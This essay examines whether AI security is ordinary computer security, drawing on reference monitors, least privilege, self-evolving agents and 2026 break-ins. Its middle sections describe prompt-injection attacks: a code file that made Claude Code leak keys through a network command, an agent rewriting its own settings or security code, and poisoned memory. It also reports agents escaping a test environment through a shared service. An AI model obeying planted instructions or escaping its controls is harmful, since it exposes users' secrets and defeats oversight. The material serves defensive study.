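# Is Securing AI an Ordinary Computer Security Problem? What Changes When the AI Can Modify Itself

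## What computer security assumes, and what it means for an AI to modify itself

Computer security is the practice of controlling who may use or change a computer and the information on it. It applies to AI systems because they run on the same chips, operating systems and networks as other software. Researchers disagree about how far ordinary security practice is enough for them. Some think it covers most of what AI systems need, provided that engineers apply it properly. Others think an AI model is already unlike other software, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from written instructions. A third view concerns AI systems that rewrite their own memory, tools, code or learned parameters. Many protections compare a system with a fixed description of it, but these systems change.

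### How ordinary security protects a system

An AI office assistant that reads an employee's email and runs commands on the company's computers is an example of an agent, an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. It takes in and produces only text, so it cannot open a file by itself. Ordinary code around the model, called the scaffold, gives it each email, carries out the commands in its output and stores its notes. If someone emails to ask for last month's invoices, the model produces a request to read the invoice folder, and other software allows or blocks that request.

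The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for security to hold. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. "Trusted" here means relied upon, whether or not the part deserves it. For AI agents, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, puts the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and its enforcement inside the trusted computing base, and leaves the model outside. A designer who follows this advice does not assume that the model is well behaved or hard to fool.

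The reference monitor enforces the policy by checking each requested action and allowing or refusing it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gives an early statement of the idea. It was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Anderson required that the monitor be tamper-proof, run on every request, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. In Anderson's assessment, the commercial operating system GCOS III failed these requirements, partly because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to examine and partly because most of it ran with the memory checks switched off. In the office, a monitor would let the assistant read the invoice folder but not the payroll folder, however the model worded the request.

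*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, gives two further rules. Least privilege gives each program and user only the permissions the job requires, which limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs an auditor has to inspect. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. If the assistant cannot read the payroll folder but can run a backup program that copies it somewhere readable, it can get around a policy that looks correct on paper.

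All of this assumes that the software on the machine is the software its owners meant to install. A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file, helps to establish that, because in practice changing even one character of the file produces a different string. This works for a file of weights as well as for a program. With a digital signature, a publisher uses a secret key to vouch for a particular file, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm the publisher's identity. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that authentication establishes "origin rather than safety or correctness", so a signed model can still behave badly.

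Attestation lets another machine check the same evidence. When the assistant's computer starts, a protected piece of hardware records the hashes of the software as it loads and signs the record. The payroll server can require this record before it accepts a connection, and refuse if the hashes do not match its list.

When someone finds a flaw, the usual response is to patch it. The vendor writes and signs a corrected version, the company's machines check the signature and install the new version, and administrators add its hash to the payroll server's list. Ordinary security therefore allows frequent change, through a process in which people know who made the change, can compare the software before and after, and can usually restore the old version.

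Changes that programs themselves request are harder, and Saltzer and Schroeder already considered them a severe complication. In their example, an administrator wants to know whether a user named O'Hara could ever read file X. The administrator has to check whether O'Hara may change the file's permissions, then whether O'Hara may change the rule about who may change them, and so on.

### Three meanings of "securing AI"

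People use the phrase "securing AI" for at least three different aims, and some of the disagreement comes from mixing them.

One aim is to protect the AI system from attackers. A thief might copy the office assistant's weights, or a stranger might send an email with a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the contract files. Such a line is a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an AI reads so that the AI will follow it as an instruction. Another aim is to protect everyone else from the system. The assistant should be unable to delete a colleague's files or break into a supplier's server, whatever led it to try. The third aim is to make the system do what its owners intend. An assistant told to reduce the number of unread emails could mark them all as read, which would fail this aim even if the assistant stayed within its permissions and resisted every attacker.

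*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016), first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015, makes a division of this kind, splitting the work into four areas. Verification concerns whether engineers built the system right, and validity concerns whether they built the right system. The paper's example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner that is asked to clean up as much dirt as possible and keeps dumping its container and cleaning up the same dirt. Security prevents manipulation by unauthorised parties, and control lets people intervene after the system begins to operate. Protection from attackers corresponds to the paper's "security", while protecting others from the system draws on both security and control.

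The dispute about ordinary computer security is mainly about protecting the system and protecting others from it. Few people claim that an assistant can learn what its employer really wants from access controls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise aims to block prohibited actions, whether they arise from an attacker, a mistake or a misaligned objective, and leaves aside how to remove deceptive behaviour from models. Security still overlaps with the problem of giving an assistant the right goals, because an assistant that pursues the wrong goal may come to act like an intruder, and the barriers then have to stop the system they were built around.

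### What counts as self-modification

Much of the literature calls self-modifying systems "self-evolving". *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions that a system must meet to count as self-evolving.

- Feedback directs the changes. The feedback may be a score, a written critique or simply the outcome of a task. An assistant that saves every email to an archive does not qualify, because nothing steers what it keeps.
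- The changes last across sessions, so that the assistant behaves differently next week because of what happened today.
- The agent decides when to change and what to change, and no person approves each step. People may still set outer limits, such as a list of components that the agent cannot touch.

Lin and colleagues apply the test to familiar systems. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned with human feedback, improved in a directed and lasting way, but people ran the process. MemGPT, which manages a store of memories for a language model, does not meet the requirement that changes be directed, because Lin and colleagues class it as a memory that only accumulates.

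Other papers use different definitions. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) defines autonomy as the absence of any human veto in the loop. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) includes early forms that it calls "proto-evolution" and describes full autonomy as an aspiration rather than the norm. A claim about what self-evolving agents do can therefore be true under one definition and false under another. If the company adds an approval gate, a step outside the assistant's control that every proposed change must pass, the assistant no longer meets the definition of Lin and colleagues, even though it still writes the changes itself.

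It also matters what is being changed. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes changes to an agent from changes to the code that the agent produces. An AI office assistant doesn't change itself by writing a spreadsheet macro for an employee, but it does if it keeps the macro and uses it in later tasks.

Lin and colleagues describe the agent at step *t* by a state with four parts:

θₜ = (Mₜ, Cₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

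| Part | What it contains | A possible change in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| M, the model | The weights | It trains on its own past replies, which shifts how it writes and decides |
| C, memory and prompts | Stored notes, instructions, worked examples, user profiles | It notes that the finance director expects answers before noon |
| T, tools | Programs and skills that the agent can call | It writes a script that adds up invoices, and keeps it |
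| W, architecture | The executable structure of the scaffold, including any code that governs further changes | It rewrites its scaffold so that a second check precedes every reply |

Whether a change counts as memory (C) or architecture (W) depends on its form. A note such as "check the attachment before replying" belongs to C because it is text that the model may ignore, while code that blocks a reply until the check has run belongs to W.

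One round of self-modification then has the form:

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

τ is the record of what the agent observed and did during the step, r is the feedback, and f is the procedure that turns them into a new state. Suppose the assistant adds up a set of invoices, and an employee replies that the total is wrong. Then τ contains the emails, the attempted sum and the answer the assistant sent, and r is the complaint. The update adds a tested script to T and leaves M, C and W unchanged. The assistant starts the next round from this new state.

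Parts of the procedure f can belong to the agent's state, in which case an assistant with access to W could rewrite the code that decides which changes to keep. This raises O'Hara's question again, with a program in O'Hara's place.

### Which parts change in present systems

Changes to memory are the most common in products. The ChatGPT app has a "Memories" feature that carries a user's preferences from one conversation to the next. Whether this counts as self-modification depends on how the feature selects what to store, and Lin and colleagues list ChatGPT as a static agent. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes finer distinctions. A stateful agent preserves information, an adaptive agent updates it from experience, and a self-evolving agent makes those updates within its own operation, so that they alter its later behaviour. Even simple memory creates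 security risks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which text on an untrusted page planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

For tools, the standard example is Voyager, a research agent that writes small programs as it explores an open-ended environment and saves the useful ones in a library. The practice is no longer purely academic. Lin and colleagues examined two open-source frameworks that anyone can install. OpenClaw adds self-evolution to an existing design, while Hermes was built around it from the start.

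Changes to architecture remain mostly a matter for research. Gödel Agent, an experimental system, repeatedly rewrites the code that determines its own behaviour.

Weights are the part that products most often leave alone. Chen and colleagues note that the parameters of deployed models do not change automatically with use. In the newest research exception, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Fan, He and colleagues gave an open model with 27 billion parameters its own weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a workspace with all training methods blocked. The model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit before it submitted or withdrew the result. Its best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had not seen. In the same family, the smallest model made no edit, and the two middle-sized models made edits that broke them.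 Each session began from the original weights, so the experiment shows single improvements rather than a series in which each builds on the last. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the researchers want a person to approve every model made this way.

In some intermediate cases, weights change through use but people still control the process. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method that Google Research presented in October 2026. The model periodically stops taking input, moves recent information into its long-term weights and practises on data that it generates, all under training rules that people define. Inc. Russia reports that the startup Trajectory sells a service that automatically retrains open models on feedback from customers' work. Its clients include Nvidia and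 Harvey, which uses the service for contract analysis. Trajectory's founders insist on human control over the training. On this evidence, weight changes that no person oversees are still confined to the laboratory, although models that change through use under human control are already on the market.

### An old question

The idea of a machine that alters its own instructions is almost as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing proposed it in a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society as a way for machines to learn from experience, though The Rio Times notes that he thought it did not by itself "get us very far".

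Computer security was on the AI research agenda by 2015. Russell and colleagues gave it a large role in their article, which accompanied an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures. They called for AI systems that run on verified low-level software, such as seL4, the core of an operating system that mathematicians and engineers had checked against a formal specification. Such software would remove whole classes of bugs, but a proof holds only if its assumptions are true.

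Russell and colleagues did not think verified foundations would be enough for every system. They listed as a separate research topic the verification of systems that modify, extend or improve themselves, "possibly many times in succession", and warned of a logical obstacle to using one formal system to show that a similar one is reliable. They also expected defenders to face attacks from "within" a system as well as from outside, and proposed research on containers for AI systems whose behaviour nobody could yet guarantee.

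Anderson also faced an insider, a legitimate user whose programs ran on the shared machine, and he responded by putting the reference monitor beyond that user's reach. Russell and colleagues were less sure that a general solution existed for AI. They suggested that if containing an arbitrary system proved too hard, engineers might do better to design the system and its container together, so that the known strengths and weaknesses of one could guide the construction of the other.

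## The case that securing AI is ordinary computer security

People who regard AI security as mostly ordinary computer security start from the fact that an intruder can compromise an AI system without knowing anything about machine learning. An AI office assistant's weights are a file on a disk, its scaffold is a program, and its messages cross the company's network. An intruder who takes over the computer can copy the weights or rewrite the scaffold.

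### "AI is just software"

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes this position on its blog. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring call AI "a type of software system" and want developers to begin with the practices that already apply to other software. They say programs that open model files should guard against malicious code hidden in them, flaws in AI products should receive CVE numbers (public identifiers for known vulnerabilities), and a product's list of components should include its models and their training data. Heather Adkins, vice president of security engineering at Google, made the same case at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event. Decipher's *AI Security ‘Is a Software Problem’* quotes her as saying "AI is just software" and reports her view that many of the techniques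 of the last thirty years apply to it.

In his 2020 Schneier on Security essay *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier predicted that attackers would mostly exploit weaknesses around a machine learning model instead of attacking the model itself. He discussed two demonstrations of attacks on models. In one, an image-recognition system mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a gun. In the other, a few stickers on a stop sign made a system read it as a speed limit sign. Schneier pointed out that an intruder could far more easily swap the labels "gun" and "turtle" inside the computer, and the software would never detect the change. He compared this with cryptography, where researchers have broken ciphers that once seemed secure, but attackers mostly exploit flaws in the software, the network or the people near the cipher.

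Schneier also recognized two weaknesses in the comparison. Machine learning lacks the mathematical foundations of cryptography, and an attacker can feed a model carefully chosen inputs through its normal interface. This is less risky for the attacker than breaking into a network and may work against more targets.

AI needs ordinary security because it runs on ordinary computers, where a flaw in the operating system can undo any protection that sits on top of it. But ordinary security may not be enough. A bank can keep every intruder out of its computers and still lend money to a fraudster with convincing papers. Lai and Spring acknowledge that "AI-specific assurance issues", such as inputs that force a model to misclassify them, remain after developers have done the standard work. They think these issues matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who wants a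 wrong answer from a model can also get one by compromising the machine underneath. Whether those are the right priorities depends on how attackers get in.

### Guarding the weights as files

Model weights fit this view best. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without the restrictions its developer placed around it. In a 2024 study for RAND, a US research institute, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues examined how to prevent such a theft. They found 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. They estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and defined five security levels to match. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a company at level 1 can stop amateurs. Level 3 is meant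 to stop cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 5 is meant to stop a state that has made the company a priority target.

Companies don't announce which level they have reached, so outsiders have to estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, puts the leading developers at roughly level 3, which would leave the weights vulnerable to theft by a determined state. The FAR.AI speaker said some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though this was becoming less common. Level 5 remains a goal, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is only the first revision of a standard for it. Systems that meet the standard are meant to resist attackers with "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art".

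Plans for closing the gap have been thin. An earlier assessment, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights from states, and it did not seem on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind's plans stopped at level 4. Companies have since published fuller safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

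A thief may not need a model's weights, because much of an AI company's advantage lies in its methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that methods are harder to guard because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some can leak in a short conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. RAND counts 44 ways to steal them. Protecting the weights is therefore not enough, but this hardly counts against the ordinary-security view, since firms in every industry have trade secrets that their employees know.

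### Break-ins through the surrounding software

Several incidents in 2026 followed the course Schneier had predicted. In April, unauthorised users went through a contractor to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the failure to a breach at Mercor, a company that handles data for AI developers, and from there to a breach at Mercor's supplier LiteLLM. In July, three researchers from Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's internal code repository in under 72 hours. They started with a malicious image on the public developer forum and spent less than $3,000 on AI use, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026).

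The October intrusion into Anthropic drew the most attention. Cathedral, a security startup only months old, took part in an Anthropic programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Its researchers tried for several days to break in and failed. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's AI agents then got in in less than 12 hours through flaws in other vendors' business software. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's most advanced models.

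The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners. It said that customers' conversations with Claude, its source code and its weights had stayed out of reach. By its account, monitoring flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff shut off the access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both had money at stake, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

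Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post. He thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better. Security researchers in TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* called the intrusion a lapse in basic cyber hygiene rather than a sophisticated AI attack.

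The target changed when the attackers changed from people to AI agents. According to Inc. Russia, Cathedral's researchers spent those first days attacking Anthropic's software directly and turned to the third-party tools only afterwards. The agents may have had an easier task, so their success doesn't necessarily show that they were more capable than the people who had failed.

Software that connects AI to other systems also has ordinary flaws. In *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, Matthews (2026) reported in November that the firm Alt Security had found dozens of vulnerabilities in software that uses the Model Context Protocol. The protocol is Anthropic's open standard for linking AI assistants to other programs. The five vulnerabilities that the firm had made public had fixes, but many of the others did not yet.

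In the April, July and October cases, the intruders got in through suppliers, a web forum and sales software, and nobody reported stolen weights. These cases support Lai and Spring's priorities. They are weaker evidence about what would happen after companies fixed these parts, because attackers take the easiest way in and have had little reason to look for another. Schneier forecast a different change, in which the security of machine learning itself would improve and leave the surrounding software as the weakest link.

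### Treating the model as an untrusted program

Securing model weights and patching sales software protects an AI company from outsiders, but it does little for a customer whose own assistant deletes the wrong files or forwards a contract to a stranger. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the strongest technical case for treating that problem as ordinary computer security. It starts from the premise that designers should leave the model outside the trusted computing base.

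The researchers base their design on operating systems, which run programs whether or not their authors were competent or honest. A program can request anything, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, decides which requests to carry out. Similarly, an agent's model may produce any request, including one planted by an attacker, and the reference monitor decides whether to allow it. An authorised person sets the monitor's policy, and nothing the model reads in an email or on a web page can expand what that policy allows. The researchers don't count a forbidden request as a security failure if the monitor blocks it. The protection should also still work if the model is replaced, because it doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

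The usual alternative is to train the model to resist manipulation. The researchers regard such training as useful but unsafe to rely on alone, because persistent attackers have repeatedly found ways around it. Explicit policies also have a property that makes them easier to improve. Let *P* be the set of actions that a policy permits, and suppose an administrator replaces it with a stricter policy *P′* that permits only some of them:

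P′ ⊆ P

Tightening a security policy cannot reopen an old hole, provided that the enforcement works and stays the same, because every action that was forbidden before is still forbidden. Retraining a model does not guarantee this, because fixing one bad response may bring back another.

The design is based on five principles. Two of them, least privilege and complete mediation, come from Saltzer and Schroeder. A third extends Anderson's requirement for a tamper-proof monitor to the whole trusted computing base. The fourth is secure information flow, which governs where data may go after a component has legitimately read it. The office assistant may need the payroll file to answer a question from the personnel manager, but it must not put a salary into an email to a supplier. The last principle, which the researchers call "human weak link", is that designers should allow for people who approve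 requests they don't understand or write policies that are too loose.

The researchers then examined eleven published attacks on AI agents and products and judged that all of them violated secure information flow. The last column of the table lists the other principles that each attack violated.

| Target | What the attack did | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message caused it to collect private data and hide them in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
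| Devin (open ports) | A web page caused the coding agent to put its files on the internet | Least privilege |
| Devin (secrets) | A web page caused it to send out stored keys | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Text in a code file caused it to send out stored keys | Least privilege |
| Cursor | A support ticket caused the code editor to leak login details | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | A web page caused a computer-using agent to paste and run a harmful command | Least privilege, human weak link |
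| ChatGPT Operator | A web page caused it to copy personal data from a site where the user was logged in | Human weak link |
| ChatGPT memory | Planted memories leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | The coding agent changed its own settings to allow an attacker's commands | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file ran code in the victim's browser and took over the account | Complete mediation |
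| Terminal DiLLMa | Control characters in a model's output hijacked the user's command window | Complete mediation |

The Claude Code case shows how the principles apply. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a programmer's computer. The programmer had to approve many of the commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but Claude Code could run one network-testing command without approval. An attacker hid an instruction in a code file. Claude Code read the file, followed the instruction, looked up secret keys stored on the machine, and ran the testing command with the keys written into the name of the computer to contact. To find that computer, the programmer's machine sent the name to the internet's directory system, where a server the attacker controlled received it.

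The standing approval to run this command with any text after it was too broad. Under least privilege, the agent could have used the command only with approved names, or only in tasks that needed it. That would still leave other overlooked commands open. An information-flow rule is broader. It lets nothing from the file of keys leave the machine by any route unless the programmer has authorised it. The rule works only if the monitor covers every route, and designers tend to forget the indirect ones. An indirect route also helped OpenAI's agents escape their test environment in the Hugging Face incident of 2026. They used a shared service that could make outside requests on their behalf.

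Stopping the agent from editing its own security settings is an equally familiar remedy for the Amp attack. Many agents don't need that ability, but losing it matters more for an agent that improves itself by changing its configuration.

The eleven cases are limited evidence. The researchers chose them, and ten come from Embrace The Red, a security blog that is also listed as an affiliation on the paper. The cases show that old principles describe a good range of new attacks, but they can't show what share of all attacks those principles would stop. The researchers also didn't build the defences and repeat the attacks against them. The classification leaves room for judgement too. For the attack on Cursor, the paper's table lists two violated principles, while the text lists four.

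### Four agents examined as operating systems

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw and three similar agents and ran their own attacks. All four agents run on the user's computer and accept add-ons from strangers. The researchers compare the model to a user of a shared machine, whom an attacker may deceive at any time, and the scaffold to the kernel, which should limit the damage. OpenClaw accumulated more than 100 CVEs within about five months of its release in November 2025.

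The researchers tried 16 attacks on each agent. They installed each agent in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that they could reset to the same clean state before each test. A monitor in the operating system recorded events such as a write to a protected file, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's own report. The attacker could send the agent messages or supply an add-on, but had no direct access to the machine. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

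Three of the agents ran with some form of sandbox, a restricted environment that exposes only certain files and connections.

| Agent | Approach | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, no sandbox by default | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox from Nvidia | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | A new version written with security as the main aim | 7 | 5 | 4 |
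| Nanobot | A core loop of under 6,000 lines, with its optional sandbox switched on | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The researchers failed to overwrite the agent's code, read secrets from its environment or collect stored passwords on all three agents that had a sandbox. They succeeded at all of these on OpenClaw, which had no sandbox. They could tell it to remove security measures from its own code, and the altered version ran after the next restart.

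Some of the remaining weaknesses came from unfinished work. OpenClaw's security audit searches add-ons for a command that runs arbitrary code, but it misses the command if the programmer puts a line break before the bracket. Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, the agent gave a user a secret that another user had told it. In the other, the agent sent messages to people who had never contacted it. Operating systems have kept users' data apart for decades, and a list of permitted recipients would deal with much of the second problem. Pirch and colleagues conclude that developers could make real progress just by combining protections that at least one of the four agents already has.

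Pirch and colleagues also write that some abilities of agents remain insecure by design, though they don't list them. The clearest candidate is that all four agents put trusted instructions and untrusted material into one shared text, and current models cannot reliably separate the two. A processor can mark an area of memory as data and refuse to execute it. Pirch and colleagues see filters against prompt injection as an attempt to do the same for models, but they don't consider the filters strong enough to be a security boundary. They recommend labelling untrusted text by its source and checking the resulting actions outside the model.

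One of their additional tests complicates the case for ignoring the model. The main results come from an open model, Qwen 3.5, which rarely refused. When the researchers ran OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 instead, only 5 of the 16 attacks worked. To save money, they did not adapt the attacks to GPT-5.5, so a patient attacker would probably do better. In IronClaw, which has stronger barriers, switching to GPT-5.5 stopped only one of the seven attacks that had worked with Qwen. A well-behaved model therefore protected OpenClaw's users from many attacks that its design did not stop, though nobody could guarantee that protection in advance.

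### Rules that are hard to write

A reference monitor needs a policy to enforce. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs for the owner to approve. An agent, however, is given its job in a sentence, and the job can grow. If a manager asks the office assistant to sort out a dispute with a supplier, nobody knows at the start whether it will need the contracts, the payment records or the director's calendar. A policy broad enough to cover every possibility violates least privilege, but a narrower one may stop the work halfway.

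Translation is a further difficulty. A monitor deals in precise actions, such as reading a particular file or connecting to a particular address. People say things like "don't share anything sensitive", and what counts as sensitive depends on the situation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets out what a correct translation would have to achieve. If *N* is the policy in ordinary language and *P* is the formal version, the two must give the same answer for every action *a* in every situation *s* that the system can reach:

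N(a, s) = P(a, s)

No program can check this with certainty, because *N* is ambiguous. Existing tools usually have a language model do the translation and don't check the result, so even a monitor that works correctly may enforce the wrong policy. Using a second model as the monitor doesn't help much, since an attacker can try to fool that one too. The researchers list this as an open problem.

Information-flow rules run into trouble for another reason. They depend on labels that travel with the data, such as "payroll" or "public". When ordinary software combines two items, engineers can follow which input went into which output. A model mixes everything it has read, and nobody can yet say reliably which parts shaped a given sentence. The cautious solution is to give the output the labels of all the inputs together:

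L(output) = L(input₁) ∪ L(input₂) ∪ … ∪ L(inputₙ)

Suppose the assistant has read one payroll record and twenty public web pages. Its next message carries the payroll label even if the message has nothing to do with payroll, and the monitor has to keep it inside the company. After a day's work, almost everything has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. A person can authorise exceptions, but Pirch and colleagues warn that people tire of approving requests and tend to grant too much.

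Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, tried to reduce the mixing. In their design, AgentSandbox, one permanent agent keeps the user's personal details and never deals with outside services. For each task, the system creates a temporary agent, gives it only the data the task requires, and deletes it afterwards. If a travel website plants an instruction in the temporary agent, deleting the agent also removes the instruction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user's own agent is benign, which the designers of the untrusted-model approach do not.

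They also wanted to spare people from writing detailed rules for medicine, finance and every other field, so they added a component that adjusts the policy on what data each temporary agent may see, based on how earlier tasks turned out. A fixed firewall still checks all traffic with the outside.

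## The case that a learned model differs from other software even when it stays fixed

A company's AI office assistant may forward a contract to a stranger because an email contains instructions to do so, even if the assistant's weights, memory, tools and scaffold never change. This can happen while the hash of the weights stays the same, the payroll server accepts the machine's attestation, and no intruder has tampered with the system. Problems like this would exist even if no AI system ever modified itself.

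Manheim, in *AI Is Not Software* (2024), traces the differences between models and other software to the way models are made. Programmers decide what a program should do, write the instructions, test them on cases chosen in advance, and find and correct the faulty lines if a test fails. A model's developers choose its structure and training data, and an algorithm then produces a huge set of numbers that nobody has chosen or looked at. No specification covers what the model should do. When it misbehaves, developers usually train it further or reword its prompt. They rarely go back to the original training data, which is the closest thing it has to source code. Manheim compares a model to a wedding photograph, which software creates and stores but which nobody would fix by debugging the camera.

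Some readers replied to Manheim that AI is still software, though it breaks some familiar expectations. One pointed out that engineers already build reliable machines from parts that sometimes fail, and that ordinary code can monitor a model and take control away from it when the risk is high. Which protections work only if a person wrote the instructions, and whether code around the model can replace those protections, matter more for security than whether AI is called software.

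### Commands and data in the same text

David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. It warns security professionals against treating prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection, an attack they already know how to stop.

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a web shop builds a command by pasting whatever a visitor types after the phrase "show the orders of". If a visitor types a name followed by a command to delete every order, the database may carry out that command too. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. The database then treats everything the visitor typed as a name to look up, even if it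 contains a command.

A database handles commands and data differently, but a language model receives the developer's instructions and outside material as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next token. David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the system to approve the candidate. Developers can put markers around the CV or train the model to give their own instructions priority. Both make such attacks, known as prompt injection, harder, but the model has only learned to distinguish instructions from data and may fail to do so. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around a separation that depends on the model.

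David C thinks a better comparison is the "confused deputy", a program that a user tricks into using powers the user lacks. For example, a supplier who cannot open the contract folder can write to an assistant that can. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose authority is behind each request. A model cannot reliably tell who is behind a request, because the request is just more text. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to limit the damage with safeguards that don't depend on a model. One simple rule is to give a model reading someone's text only that person's privileges, so that an assistant reading a stranger's email could do no more than the stranger could. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

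SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications, this time without an equivalent of the parameterised query.

### Four poor fits

In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) look beyond prompt injection and describe four places where established security fits agents badly. Some of them were also on the team that later proposed leaving the model outside the trusted computing base, and the earlier paper helps explain that proposal.

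In many agents the model is inside the trusted computing base, because nothing else prevents a harmful action if the model agrees to it. Christodorescu and colleagues ask what anyone could build on a processor whose block on running data as code worked only most of the time. Suppose a model acts as the reference monitor and correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests. If an attacker makes 100 attempts and the results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

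1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

A monitor that is right 99.99% of the time reduces the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts to about 1%, but 10,000 attempts bring the chance back to 63%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, and real attempts are not. A model that refuses a message once may refuse it every time, which helps the defender, but an attacker who rewords the message after each failure may become more likely to succeed.

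The 99% would also be hard to establish because it depends on the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had reached the ceiling of the usual robustness tests, yet its previous models were highly vulnerable to an AI system it had trained to attack them.

A defence can be secure even if an attack could succeed by chance, as long as that chance has a known bound. An attacker might guess a 128-bit cryptographic key, but each guess has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being right, and long-studied mathematical assumptions suggest that no shortcut exists. Nobody has a comparable bound for attacks on a language model, and Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on one.

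An agent's permissions also have to change with its task, and changing them is riskier once the agent has read something an attacker could have written. Suppose a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Under least privilege, the agent could only open that page and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, which requires different permissions. By now the agent has read the page, which may contain an attacker's message. If software bases the new permissions on everything the agent has seen, the attacker can influence them. Clearing the agent's context first is safer, but it also discards what the agent has learned.

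Where to enforce a policy is also unclear. Many browser agents work through clicks and keystrokes, and the same click can open a menu on one page and make a payment on another. A rule about clicks would therefore not help, and a rule against payments has to be applied where payments are visible. The research system ceLLMate checks the messages that the browser sends to websites, because a payment has to produce such a message however the agent clicked.

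Finally, agents have to accept some instructions from outside. They learn to use a tool by reading documentation that someone else wrote, so they would be much less useful if they ignored all such text. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to a browser, which constantly runs code from websites. Browsers limit what each piece of code can do according to the site it came from, but agents lack a dependable way to trace an instruction to its source or to limit which of their powers it can use. A website's owner also chooses what code a page loads, whereas an agent's user often gives a vague task and expects the agent to find the remaining instructions itself.

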